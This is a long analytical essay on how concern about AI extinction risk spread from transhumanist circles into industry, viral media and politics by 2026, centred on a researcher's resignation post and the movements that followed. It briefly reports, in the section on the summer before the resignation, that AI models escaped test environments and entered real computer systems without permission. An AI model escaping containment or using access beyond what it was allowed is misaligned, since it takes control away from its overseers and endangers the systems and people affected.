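Bostrom's career changed when he met James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, covering a few people for three years. The institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement at first, and AI became its main subject only in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to improve quickly.

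Meanwhile Yudkowsky was blogging about how to reason better, first with the economist Robin Hanson and from 2009 on LessWrong, a forum he founded. Many readers came for the advice on reasoning and came across the argument about AI there. They were an unusual audience. In a 2023 survey of the forum's users, the median age was 29, more than half worked in computing, and two thirds were atheists.

Effective altruists became concerned about AI for a different reason. In 2009 Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, founded a charity whose members give a tenth of their income to causes such as treating tropical diseases. Effective altruists choose causes by asking how important, tractable and neglected each one is. Beard and Torres say that many chose AI because so few people were working on it that an extra researcher or dollar seemed to achieve more there, and not necessarily because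 they thought it the most likely cause of catastrophe.

| Stage | Who carried the idea | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Extropian and SL4 lists, 1990s and 2000s | Transhumanists | Almost nobody; members wrote in their spare time |
| Singularity Institute, from 2000 | Yudkowsky and a small staff | The Atkinses, then Peter Thiel and other technology investors |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord | James Martin, later Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy |
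| LessWrong, from 2009 | Bloggers and programmers | At first, the Singularity Institute's donors |
| Effective altruism, from 2009 | Students, philosophers, charity workers | Members' pledges, then Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and briefly Sam Bankman-Fried |
| AI companies, from 2010 | Researchers and some founders | Investors |

The table supports the earlier suspicion that money better explains how these groups grew than how they began. It also shows how few donors the idea depended on. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed, and he turned out to have defrauded his customers. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropian list in 1996. Oxford had frozen hiring at Bostrom's institute in late 2020, and by the time it closed the institute in April 2024, other people were spreading the warning.

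### Fewer beliefs to accept

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves. In the first, Bostrom and other transhumanists worried about anything that might stop humanity from becoming something greater. Effective altruists led the second, which asked people to give great weight to the many people who might live in the future but did not require them to want to become posthuman. The third wave brought in researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy, who disagree about ethics and study how a society's weaknesses can combine to cause its collapse. The waves overlap, and some scholars have belonged to more than one.

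The first wave's goals limited its audience. Beard and Torres write that most people would probably "conclude that the field is absurd" if its purpose was to conquer nature and create astronomical numbers of future people. Newcomers had to accept fewer unusual beliefs with each later wave. The warning that eventually reached the public required fewer still, since anyone who wants their children to live has a reason to care whether AI will kill everyone.

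Torres used to be a longtermist, someone who gives priority to the distant future, and is now a prominent critic of longtermism, so the history's harsher judgements come from one side of the dispute. But the sequence of events is easy to check against the published papers, and it suggests that a concern can spread beyond a small community when outsiders adopt the conclusion without the philosophy behind it.

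### The people building AI were listening

The idea reached the AI industry before it reached any church or union. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which had begun as one chapter of a book on catastrophic risks. It became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, then a 29-year-old investor, called it the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI. Ough credits Musk with the first major funding for technical research on AI safety. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly out of fear that someone less careful would build superintelligence first. Several of its staff left in 2021 to start Anthropic, for much the same reason.

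Researchers took the same route. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at Bostrom's institute and later helped develop the training method behind today's chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. So many people had friends in both communities that Centola and Macy would call the connection a wide bridge.

As a result, the companies most likely to create the danger employed hundreds of people who believed in it, and outsiders could reasonably suspect that talk of an all-powerful technology was advertising. Some of the best-informed people also risked losing their salaries and shares if they spoke out.

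### Crocodiles closer to the boat

Politicians were harder to interest. For *Existential Advocacy*, the law professor John Bliss interviewed 53 people and spent time with a group of lawyers who wanted to protect future generations. One advocate said that lawmakers often ask how they can think about existential risk when "we've got so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Another pointed out that future generations, who have the most at stake, cannot travel back in time to complain.

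These lawmakers did not deny the danger. In the terms used earlier, they had reached awareness and perhaps agreement, but not priority. Bliss blames both psychology and political incentives, much as Wiener and Drezner do. But the quotation is an advocate's account of what politicians say, and a busy legislator may mention crocodiles because it is politer than calling a visitor's argument far-fetched.

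Bliss also found that the advocates' way of choosing goals fitted awkwardly with recruiting a broader movement. They used a formal process meant to have the greatest impact and to guard against bias. A method that favours neglected problems helps advocates find causes few people have heard of, but it may also lead them to move on once millions of people care.

### Famous names, then a definite demand

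OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months the warning had much better-known spokesmen. The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the danger written at Yudkowsky's institute, describes Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever as the three most-cited living scientists in the field.

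The same introduction quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10 percent and, on another occasion, the existential threat at more than 50 percent. Because these estimates differ so much, they are better evidence that he was worried than of how large the risk is.

Governments responded quickly. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Then interest faded, as Downs would have predicted. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

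The 2023 sentence contained no specific proposals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who by then ran the former Singularity Institute, called on governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. In a post of the same title for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that the book was an instant bestseller and that its admirers ranged from the actress Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. In January 2026, a congressman held up a copy in a committee room.

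In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signers included Bannon, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Of the items on the earlier checklist, the cause now had a stable demand, which it had lacked in 2023, but it still had no victims to point to.

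### The summer before the resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. The incidents were something close to a near miss, and both companies paused some of their evaluations. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology.

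On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". He added that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, though he had worked there for only a few weeks or months.

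Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the audience at more than 100 million people overnight. The post had over 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), and 173 million 15 days later, so most of the attention came in the first two days. X can count the same person several times, so these figures can overstate the number of people who saw the post. Still, Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew only 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

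### Did his colleagues make the difference?

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blog, argues that the post spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI systems the right goals, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". paddo contrasts this with earlier resignations, which the companies met with silence.

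Hubinger's reply came early enough that it could have helped the post spread overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had reported it by half past midnight in California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but that interview can't have caused much of the spread, because it came on 13 September, when the post already had about 169 million views.

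The contrast with earlier resignations is less sharp than paddo suggests. When Leike quit, Altman publicly agreed with him that OpenAI had much more to do. The heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about extinction in 2023. The new element in September seems to have been a senior employee promptly agreeing with a colleague who had quit in protest, and giving a number.

The July letter probably made it easier for insiders to support Coxon in public, because more than 1,100 people in the industry had recently signed something similar and kept their jobs. Like the people in Granovetter's square, each could wait for others to go first, and by September many had. But the letter itself drew much less attention than Coxon did, even though its signatories were far more senior, so insiders' agreement was not enough to make a warning spread.

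### Were people already angry about AI?

When Hinton left Google, most people had no quarrel with AI, but by 2026 many objected to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that three polling projects all found American opinion shifting in February and March from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. In polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov, at least 71 percent opposed having a data centre nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants.

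Local campaigns blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. During the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building. A data centre scores much like the polluting plant on the earlier checklist because it has neighbours, an owner and a planning meeting where people can object.

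This explains the politicians' response better than it explains the post's reach. A senator who knows that voters in both parties dislike AI companies takes little risk by agreeing with someone who has just denounced two of them. But nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's warning were the ones worried about electricity bills. His post did not mention those bills, and X has readers worldwide.

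In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert says earlier warnings had failed to catch on. He thinks the year's escaped models and OpenAI's surprising results in mathematics made people more receptive. This is plausible, since the escapes gave people an image of an AI that its makers could not contain, and Wiener thought rare catastrophes lacked such an image.

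| Warning | Public support from colleagues | Recent escapes by AI models | Data centres | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Limited | No | Hardly an issue | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Little reported | No | Opinion just turning | About 1 million |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Prompt and specific | Yes | Majority opposed | 173 million |

Three conditions changed between Sharma's post and Coxon's, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered most. Coxon's argument was much the same as the others', which counts against the idea that he simply had a better one.

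### How much was luck?

A small increase in how readily people share something can greatly increase how many people it reaches. Suppose 100,000 people initially see a post, and every 100 viewers bring in 90 new ones. The next rounds add 90,000 viewers, then 81,000, and so on, for a total of 1 million. If every 100 viewers instead bring in 99.9 new ones, an increase of 11 percent, the total is 100 million, which is 100 times as large.

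A modest rise in public hostility to AI could therefore have turned an audience of Sharma's size into one of Coxon's. A few lucky reposts in the first hour could have done the same. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the titles. The others were split among eight copies of the site, all starting from zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier visitors to their copy had downloaded each song. One song of middling quality came first in one copy and fortieth in another.

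The repost figures also suggest amplification. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for its first million views, or one for every 200 views. Coxon's had 164,000 for 169 million, or about one for every 1,030. Coxon's readers were about a fifth as likely to repost, so widely followed accounts, news coverage and X's recommendations may have contributed more to his post's reach. The comparison is rough, because people usually share a post less once it has spread beyond those who already care about the subject.

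Some critics think Coxon's thread spread by arrangement rather than luck. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues that an apparently coordinated effort moved the idea into the mainstream. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, adds that Coxon had ties to effective altruism before he worked on AI, including a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022, which Goertzel cites second-hand. Goertzel runs a project to build human-level AI and has argued with this community for years, but he grants that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

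If Goertzel is right about this history, Coxon's alarm mostly predated his work as a programmer. That matters for how we weigh his testimony, but it does little to explain the 173 million views. Advocates had also prepared publicity for the 2023 statement and the 2025 book, with more famous names and more time, and neither spread like this. Lambert calls the launch "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved expected the result.

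Most likely, the summer's incidents and resentment of AI companies made a large reaction possible, the replies from Coxon's colleagues made his warning hard to dismiss, and it was chance that the reaction came to his warning rather than someone else's. We can partly test this by watching what happens to later warnings from insiders. They should get much more attention than Sharma's did if the public had become readier to listen, but most should get little if Coxon's warning spread mainly by luck.

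### Does it matter that everyone was saying it?

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described availability cascades, in which people repeat an alarm, the repetition makes the danger easier to recall and more believable, and so more people repeat it. They distinguished two forces that keep a cascade going. People who know little about a subject reasonably take other people's concern as evidence, and people who have doubts may keep quiet, or even join in, because they don't want to seem callous or foolish. Campaigners who understand this can start a cascade on purpose.

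The first force can mislead people even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or mistaken, and people judge it one after another. Each person has a private clue that is right 60 percent of the time, and sees what everyone before them concluded. If the first two people agree, the third should agree with them whatever their own clue suggests, because two clues outweigh one. The same goes for everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the third person.

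A lone person with one clue would be right 60 percent of the time, so two people in a row are both right 36 percent of the time and both wrong 16 percent of the time. When a crowd forms, it is therefore right 36 times out of 52, or about 69 percent of the time, whether it contains ten people or ten million. A vote among 1,000 people who had each used only their own clue would almost always be right. The crowd wastes nearly all of its members' knowledge because nobody after the second person adds any.

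A cascade is therefore weak evidence that a warning is true, and it isn't evidence that the warning is false. If a warning has a 10 percent chance of being right, and true and false warnings each have a one in five chance of setting off a cascade, then seeing a cascade should leave our estimate at 10 percent. If true warnings were twice as likely as false ones to set off a cascade, our estimate should rise to about 18 percent. People who dismiss a fear because it has gone viral are making the same mistake as those who believe it for that reason. The fallout scare of the 1950s and the famine scare of the 1970s both spread through repetition, but only the danger from fallout was more or less what campaigners said it was.

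Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called the September episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought once enough others have done so to make it safe. In an availability cascade, people come to think something new. Hubinger and Benton were probably revealing views they already held, while most of their readers were probably forming new ones. A preference cascade is more informative because each person who speaks up is reporting a view they had formed earlier.

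Coxon claimed that many people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and that it really could. Hubinger and Benton know what their colleagues believe, so their support is strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second. Anthropic attracts people who already fear superintelligence, and many of them learned the argument from the same few books and forums, so their opinions are far from independent. Lambert, who knows many people at these companies, describes them as working with "a religious energy" and considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He does take seriously the risk that people will use AI to attack infrastructure or to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

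### The senators and the president

Politicians responded to the episode almost at once. Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, said he would introduce a bill he had already been preparing to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI gained more salience with the American public in a week than in the previous year. Earlier warnings had mostly failed to change the issue's salience, though a jump within a week is little indication of how long the increase will last.

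People agreed less about what to do. Forlini complained that Coxon unsettled readers without telling them what they could do about it. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, but that is a task for governments, not ordinary readers. Amodei, who shared much of Coxon's diagnosis, wrote that pacing the technology did not mean halting the training of new models.

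Opponents organised within days. Johnston, who sympathises with the safety advocates, used AI tools to help collect more than 10,000 posts and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomsday cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". He found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, although some of the busiest had no known ties to any of them. He searched for critics, so his data can't show whether they were more coordinated than the people they criticised, and he acknowledges that well-funded groups also promoted the warnings.

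Before the end of the month, President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Cruz is also a Republican, so the party had not yet settled on a position. American politicians took roughly two decades after Hansen's testimony to divide along party lines over global warming, whereas Trump took a side on AI takeover within three weeks of Coxon's post.

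## Which broad movements have taken up AI extinction risk?

On 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's post, Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist broadcaster, spoke about AI at the same conference in Washington, though they agree about little else. AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) identifies the host as the Future of Life Institute, one of the small organisations that had worried about AI for over a decade. Curi's *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (2026) had reported the day before the conference that Coxon would join them.

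People can support a freeze on AI for different reasons. A nurse might want one because hospitals are using AI to cut staff, and a student because she expects AI to kill everyone. They could sign the same petition. If every hospital promised never to replace a nurse with a machine, the nurse might be satisfied, but the student would be as frightened as before. To find out whether a movement has taken up extinction risk, we therefore need to look at its reasons as well as its demands.

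| Constituency | Furthest step on AI in general | Furthest step on extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable, a new group on the left | Organised demand | Organised demand, as one reason among several |
| Trade unions | Organised demand | Agreement at most, through joint statements |
| Climate groups | Organised demand | Agreement among some leaders |
| Populist right | Organised demand | Organised demand from a few figures |
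| Catholic Church | Lasting commitment | Agreement that the danger deserves attention |
| Progressive Democrats in Congress | Organised demand | Organised demand, in a bill |

These placements rest mostly on public statements by leaders, and members may hold these views more or less strongly than those statements suggest. Most of these groups took up extinction risk within the past two years, too recently to have shown lasting commitment.

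### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026, a few weeks before Coxon resigned. Climate activists, civil-rights leaders and national union leaders founded it, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the climate campaign 350.org (Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026)).

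Irreplaceable promises on its home page to win "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and existential risk is the sole basis for the third. "A say" means that ordinary Americans should decide how AI gets used, and "a stake" means that they should share in the wealth it creates. The slowdown is meant to stop anyone from building AI that poses "existential risks to humans and the planet".

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* starts with anger "over data centers, electric bills, layoffs, and what AI is doing to our kids". The group wants to turn that anger into a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028, and have binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. Catastrophic risk appears only at the 2029 stage, last in a list of things the new law should cover.

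The next table counts the sentences on each page that mention each theme. One sentence can count more than once.

| Theme | Home page | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Power and money of AI companies | 6 | 4 |
| Existential or catastrophic risk | 2 | 2 |
| Threats to jobs | 3 | 1 |
| Harm to children | 2 | 1 |
| Electricity bills | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 0 |

Irreplaceable gives existential risk about as much space as jobs or children, and gives company power more than twice as much as any of them. The disarmament activists Benford studied were divided over who was to blame for the nuclear threat. Irreplaceable's emphasis on company power solves this problem, because it blames the same few executives for electricity bills and for what it calls a "doomsday machine".

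The group gave extinction much more prominence after Coxon's post. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for its first national protest, quotes seven people, including Coxon, Evan Hubinger and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. All seven quotations are about how dangerous advanced AI is or how fast it is developing, and none mentions jobs or electricity. The page continues, "The people building AI say it could kill us all", before turning to jobs, climate and surveillance. Attributing the claim to the industry is clever because a supporter who doubts it can still be angry at companies that believe it and keep building AI anyway.

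*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) argues for copying the nuclear freeze campaign of 1982, which is where the word "freeze" comes from. Lovely calls the AI companies' work the "Obsoleting Project", a race to replace people with machines. That description is broad enough to cover both job loss and human extinction. Lovely also stresses that support for the nuclear freeze extended well beyond the left. Its first ballot question won 59 percent of the vote in Massachusetts districts that Reagan carried.

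### Twenty-two partners

By October, Irreplaceable listed 22 partners for the walkout. At least three of them, Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, exist because of the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the others are progressive groups that organise young people, women, immigrants or climate activists. The list includes one national union and no church. The nuclear freeze campaign won the support of 25 national unions and most of the large denominations, though this took more than two years.

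The partners' other work suggests that extinction is not a priority for most of them. The home page of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, lists campaigns on immigration enforcement, elections and a Green New Deal, but none on AI. One of these campaigns, Schools Drop ICE, is also listed as a separate partner of the walkout, so the partner list counts Sunrise twice. In the spring, Sunrise members were concentrating on turning Democratic candidates against AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, according to *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves* (Weigel, 2026).

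National Nurses United has a clearer position on AI, but it is about hospitals. In a 2025 statement released by the consumer group Public Citizen, another of the partners, the union's president objected to using patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI and to employers using AI to cut labour costs. She supported AI that helps nurses care for patients. The union may have gone further since then, but on this evidence it shares a demand with people who fear extinction without having adopted their argument.

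### How many people walked out?

On 20 October, people rallied across 50 cities and college campuses, KQED reports. About two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, carrying signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Dozens took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus and at Fordham University, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). One student worried about entry-level programming jobs, and another said people could no longer write a basic essay without AI.

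In Boston, organisers expected students from seven universities to gather outside the State House to hear speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety (Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026)). Irreplaceable had listed 22 sites beforehand, 19 of them campuses.

If the 50 sites drew between 25 and 100 people each, the national total was between 1,250 and 5,000. Three days earlier, an estimated 7 to 9 million people had joined about 3,000 No Kings demonstrations against President Trump, according to International Viewpoint's *Millions Join No Kings Demonstrations for Free and Fair Elections*. On these figures, there were at least 1,400 No Kings protesters for every person who walked out over AI. A big crowd in one or two cities could raise the walkout's total, but it would probably still be far smaller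 than the No Kings turnout.

The comparison is a little unfair to Irreplaceable, which was two months old and asked people to leave work or class on a Tuesday. No Kings took place on a Saturday, two and a half weeks before an election, and was the fourth protest of its kind. Thunberg's school strike also began with one person. But Women's March, one of the partners, had helped bring out millions of people in January 2017. If the partners had made the walkout a priority for their own members, it would surely have been larger.

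### Climate activists find a winnable fight

Climate groups have more reason than most to oppose AI companies, because data centres use so much power. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes activists turning to local data centre fights as national climate policy stalls. One organiser's group chat for opponents has about 350 members in 40 states. Yoder adds that the movement has attracted a much broader and more bipartisan coalition than the Green New Deal did. These activists mainly object to emissions, pollution and injustice, and would object to any industrial site that used as much power for the same reasons.

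Environmental organisations have also begun to work on AI policy. In *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, Low (2026) presents their efforts as a response to companies that hide AI's energy use and climate impact.

Bill McKibben, the best-known founder of 350.org, goes further in *A human environmentalism* (McKibben, 2026). He cites pollution from data centres, the threat to jobs, and the view of "serious people" that AI has a real chance of killing most or all of us, and he considers these good reasons to pull the plug if we still can. But he also calls global warming "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced and says the essay is a digression from his usual subject. Much of it is about what AI might do to the meaning of human life. McKibben therefore seems to agree with the extinction warning without giving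 it priority.

### Is the warning a trick?

Part of the left rejects the extinction argument because of who is making it. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) calls superintelligence typical Silicon Valley hype based on cult-like beliefs. She points out that Elon Musk's SpaceX used the prospect of superintelligence to attract investors. In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) argues that the industry's talk of a rogue AI apocalypse conceals reactionary political aims.

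These critics and Irreplaceable blame the same executives, but Irreplaceable treats the warnings as an admission, while Maréchal and Wallens treat them as marketing or a distraction. The hype theory explains why a chief executive might exaggerate what AI can do. It is a weaker explanation for warnings from someone like Coxon, who gave up his shares, or from academics who have no AI to sell.

Other writers on the left took up the subject years before 2026. In 2022, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* argued that socialists, who want to share power more equally, should also care about people born after us, a concern it called "perfectly compatible with a socialist worldview". Few organisations on the left acted on the argument until they also had data centres and layoffs to oppose.

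### The unions sign a statement

In March 2026, several labour organisations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the union federation's technology arm. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI, which all campaign against superintelligence, also signed. The declaration calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement did. It also calls for protecting children, limiting monopolies and making companies legally responsible for harm.

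A union can sign a long list like this mainly for the items about work. The year before, the teachers' federation had accepted money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI. A teacher can consistently use a chatbot and oppose superintelligence, but a union that thought these companies might soon kill its members would probably hesitate to partner with them. Better evidence of uptake would be a resolution on superintelligence at a union's own convention, or a union spending its own money on the issue.

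### The populist right

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, and Bannon campaigned against it. So did Republican governors, 40 state attorneys-general from both parties, and groups on the left such as Public Citizen. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan.

Opponents mostly talked about children, artists and states' rights. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. The vote showed that the AI industry was weaker in Washington than it had looked, but senators could vote as they did without having any opinion about extinction.

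Bannon has taken up the extinction argument more fully than most politicians on the right. He signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Bannon's programme had been attacking transhumanism for years, and its specialist on the subject, Joe Allen, published a book in 2023 describing transhumanism as a war against humanity. Allen thinks many of the changes that transhumanists such as Bostrom hope for would themselves be a catastrophe. But he and the transhumanists both want to stop a machine that kills everyone, so they can support the same ban for now.

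Conservative parents are a larger constituency with a different concern. The Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) announced a coalition of parents, technologists and conservative policy leaders. Its launch video showed parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children and coached some of them to suicide. Such harm is a suddenly imposed grievance in Walsh's sense, with a named victim and a company to blame. The group wants AI safeguards, and people can join it without believing in superintelligence.

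Among elected Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri had the clearest proposal before 2026. In September 2025 he and a Democrat introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced AI for government testing, including tests for the risk that people might lose control of it. A year later, Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." His remark is more striking because he had led the campaign against state laws, but he risked little by making it. A vote for binding limits would be much better evidence that he had changed his mind. It would also mean opposing Trump, who has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

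### What have the churches endorsed?

Religious groups were the nuclear freeze's most important backers, according to the historian Henry Maar, whom Lovely cites. In 1983, the American Catholic bishops supported a verifiable halt to new nuclear weapons by both the United States and the Soviet Union.

The Catholic Church has also worked on AI for years. In 2020 the Vatican persuaded Microsoft and IBM to sign ethical principles for AI. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour, much as factories had under Leo XIII. A year later he devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. A Catholic can share these concerns about dignity and work without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

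The Vatican did address extinction directly in January 2025, in a doctrinal note on AI published under Pope Francis. Its discussion of weapons mentions researchers' fear that AI could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself" and says this danger deserves serious attention. The note shares the concern, but in one paragraph out of 117, and that paragraph is mainly about war, on which the Church already had a long tradition of teaching.

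Some American evangelicals have been more specific. In May 2025 two well-known pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump to warn against smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, which later signed the Pro-Human declaration. The pastors did not ask their followers to march or vote on the issue. If a bishops' conference or a large denomination endorsed an AI freeze and preached about it, the churches would be doing about AI what they did about nuclear weapons.

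### One bill and forty-seven ballot measures

On 3 September, five days before Coxon's famous post, Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a ban on superintelligence after a series of AI-powered cyberattacks. They also wanted to pause development of the most advanced models until a new agency could monitor them, according to Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*. Casar said that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

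The bill they presented on 23 September would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Anyone who broke the restrictions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to the existing one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026).

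Sanders and Casar already had an economic programme before they made the extinction argument. Sanders had been the first member of Congress to call for a halt to building data centres. Earlier in the year, Casar had urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stood with workers against billionaires. The new bill goes well beyond that programme, because a permanent ban on superintelligence would make little sense as a way to lower electricity costs. The bill is therefore good evidence that two leading figures on the left have adopted the extinction argument, but not that their party has.

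Other Democrats were moving in the same direction more cautiously. By July, some were running for office on AI safety and others were introducing moratoriums on data centres, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). In June, the political fund Guardrails had about $5 million to support candidates who favoured regulation, while an opposing industry-backed fund, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million (The Next Web (2026)).

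Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November midterms. In a Senate speech afterwards, Sanders called the results "an unmistakable message" and again demanded that Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

The results show how voters feel about data centres, but they are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because a voter worried about noise, water or electricity prices would vote the same way as one who feared superintelligence. Local restrictions are also a weak tool for preventing extinction, because a company can often build in the next county. In the freeze ballots of 1982, people voted directly on whether the superpowers should stop making nuclear weapons. A ballot question on superintelligence itself would be a much better test of concern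 about extinction than the 47 questions on data centres.

### A smaller version in Britain

British opposition to AI has a similar mixture of motives. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at Leicester who has put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She volunteers for PauseAI and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. The article also describes artists whose work AI companies have used without permission, graduates who fear for their careers, and people worried about data centres' electricity use.

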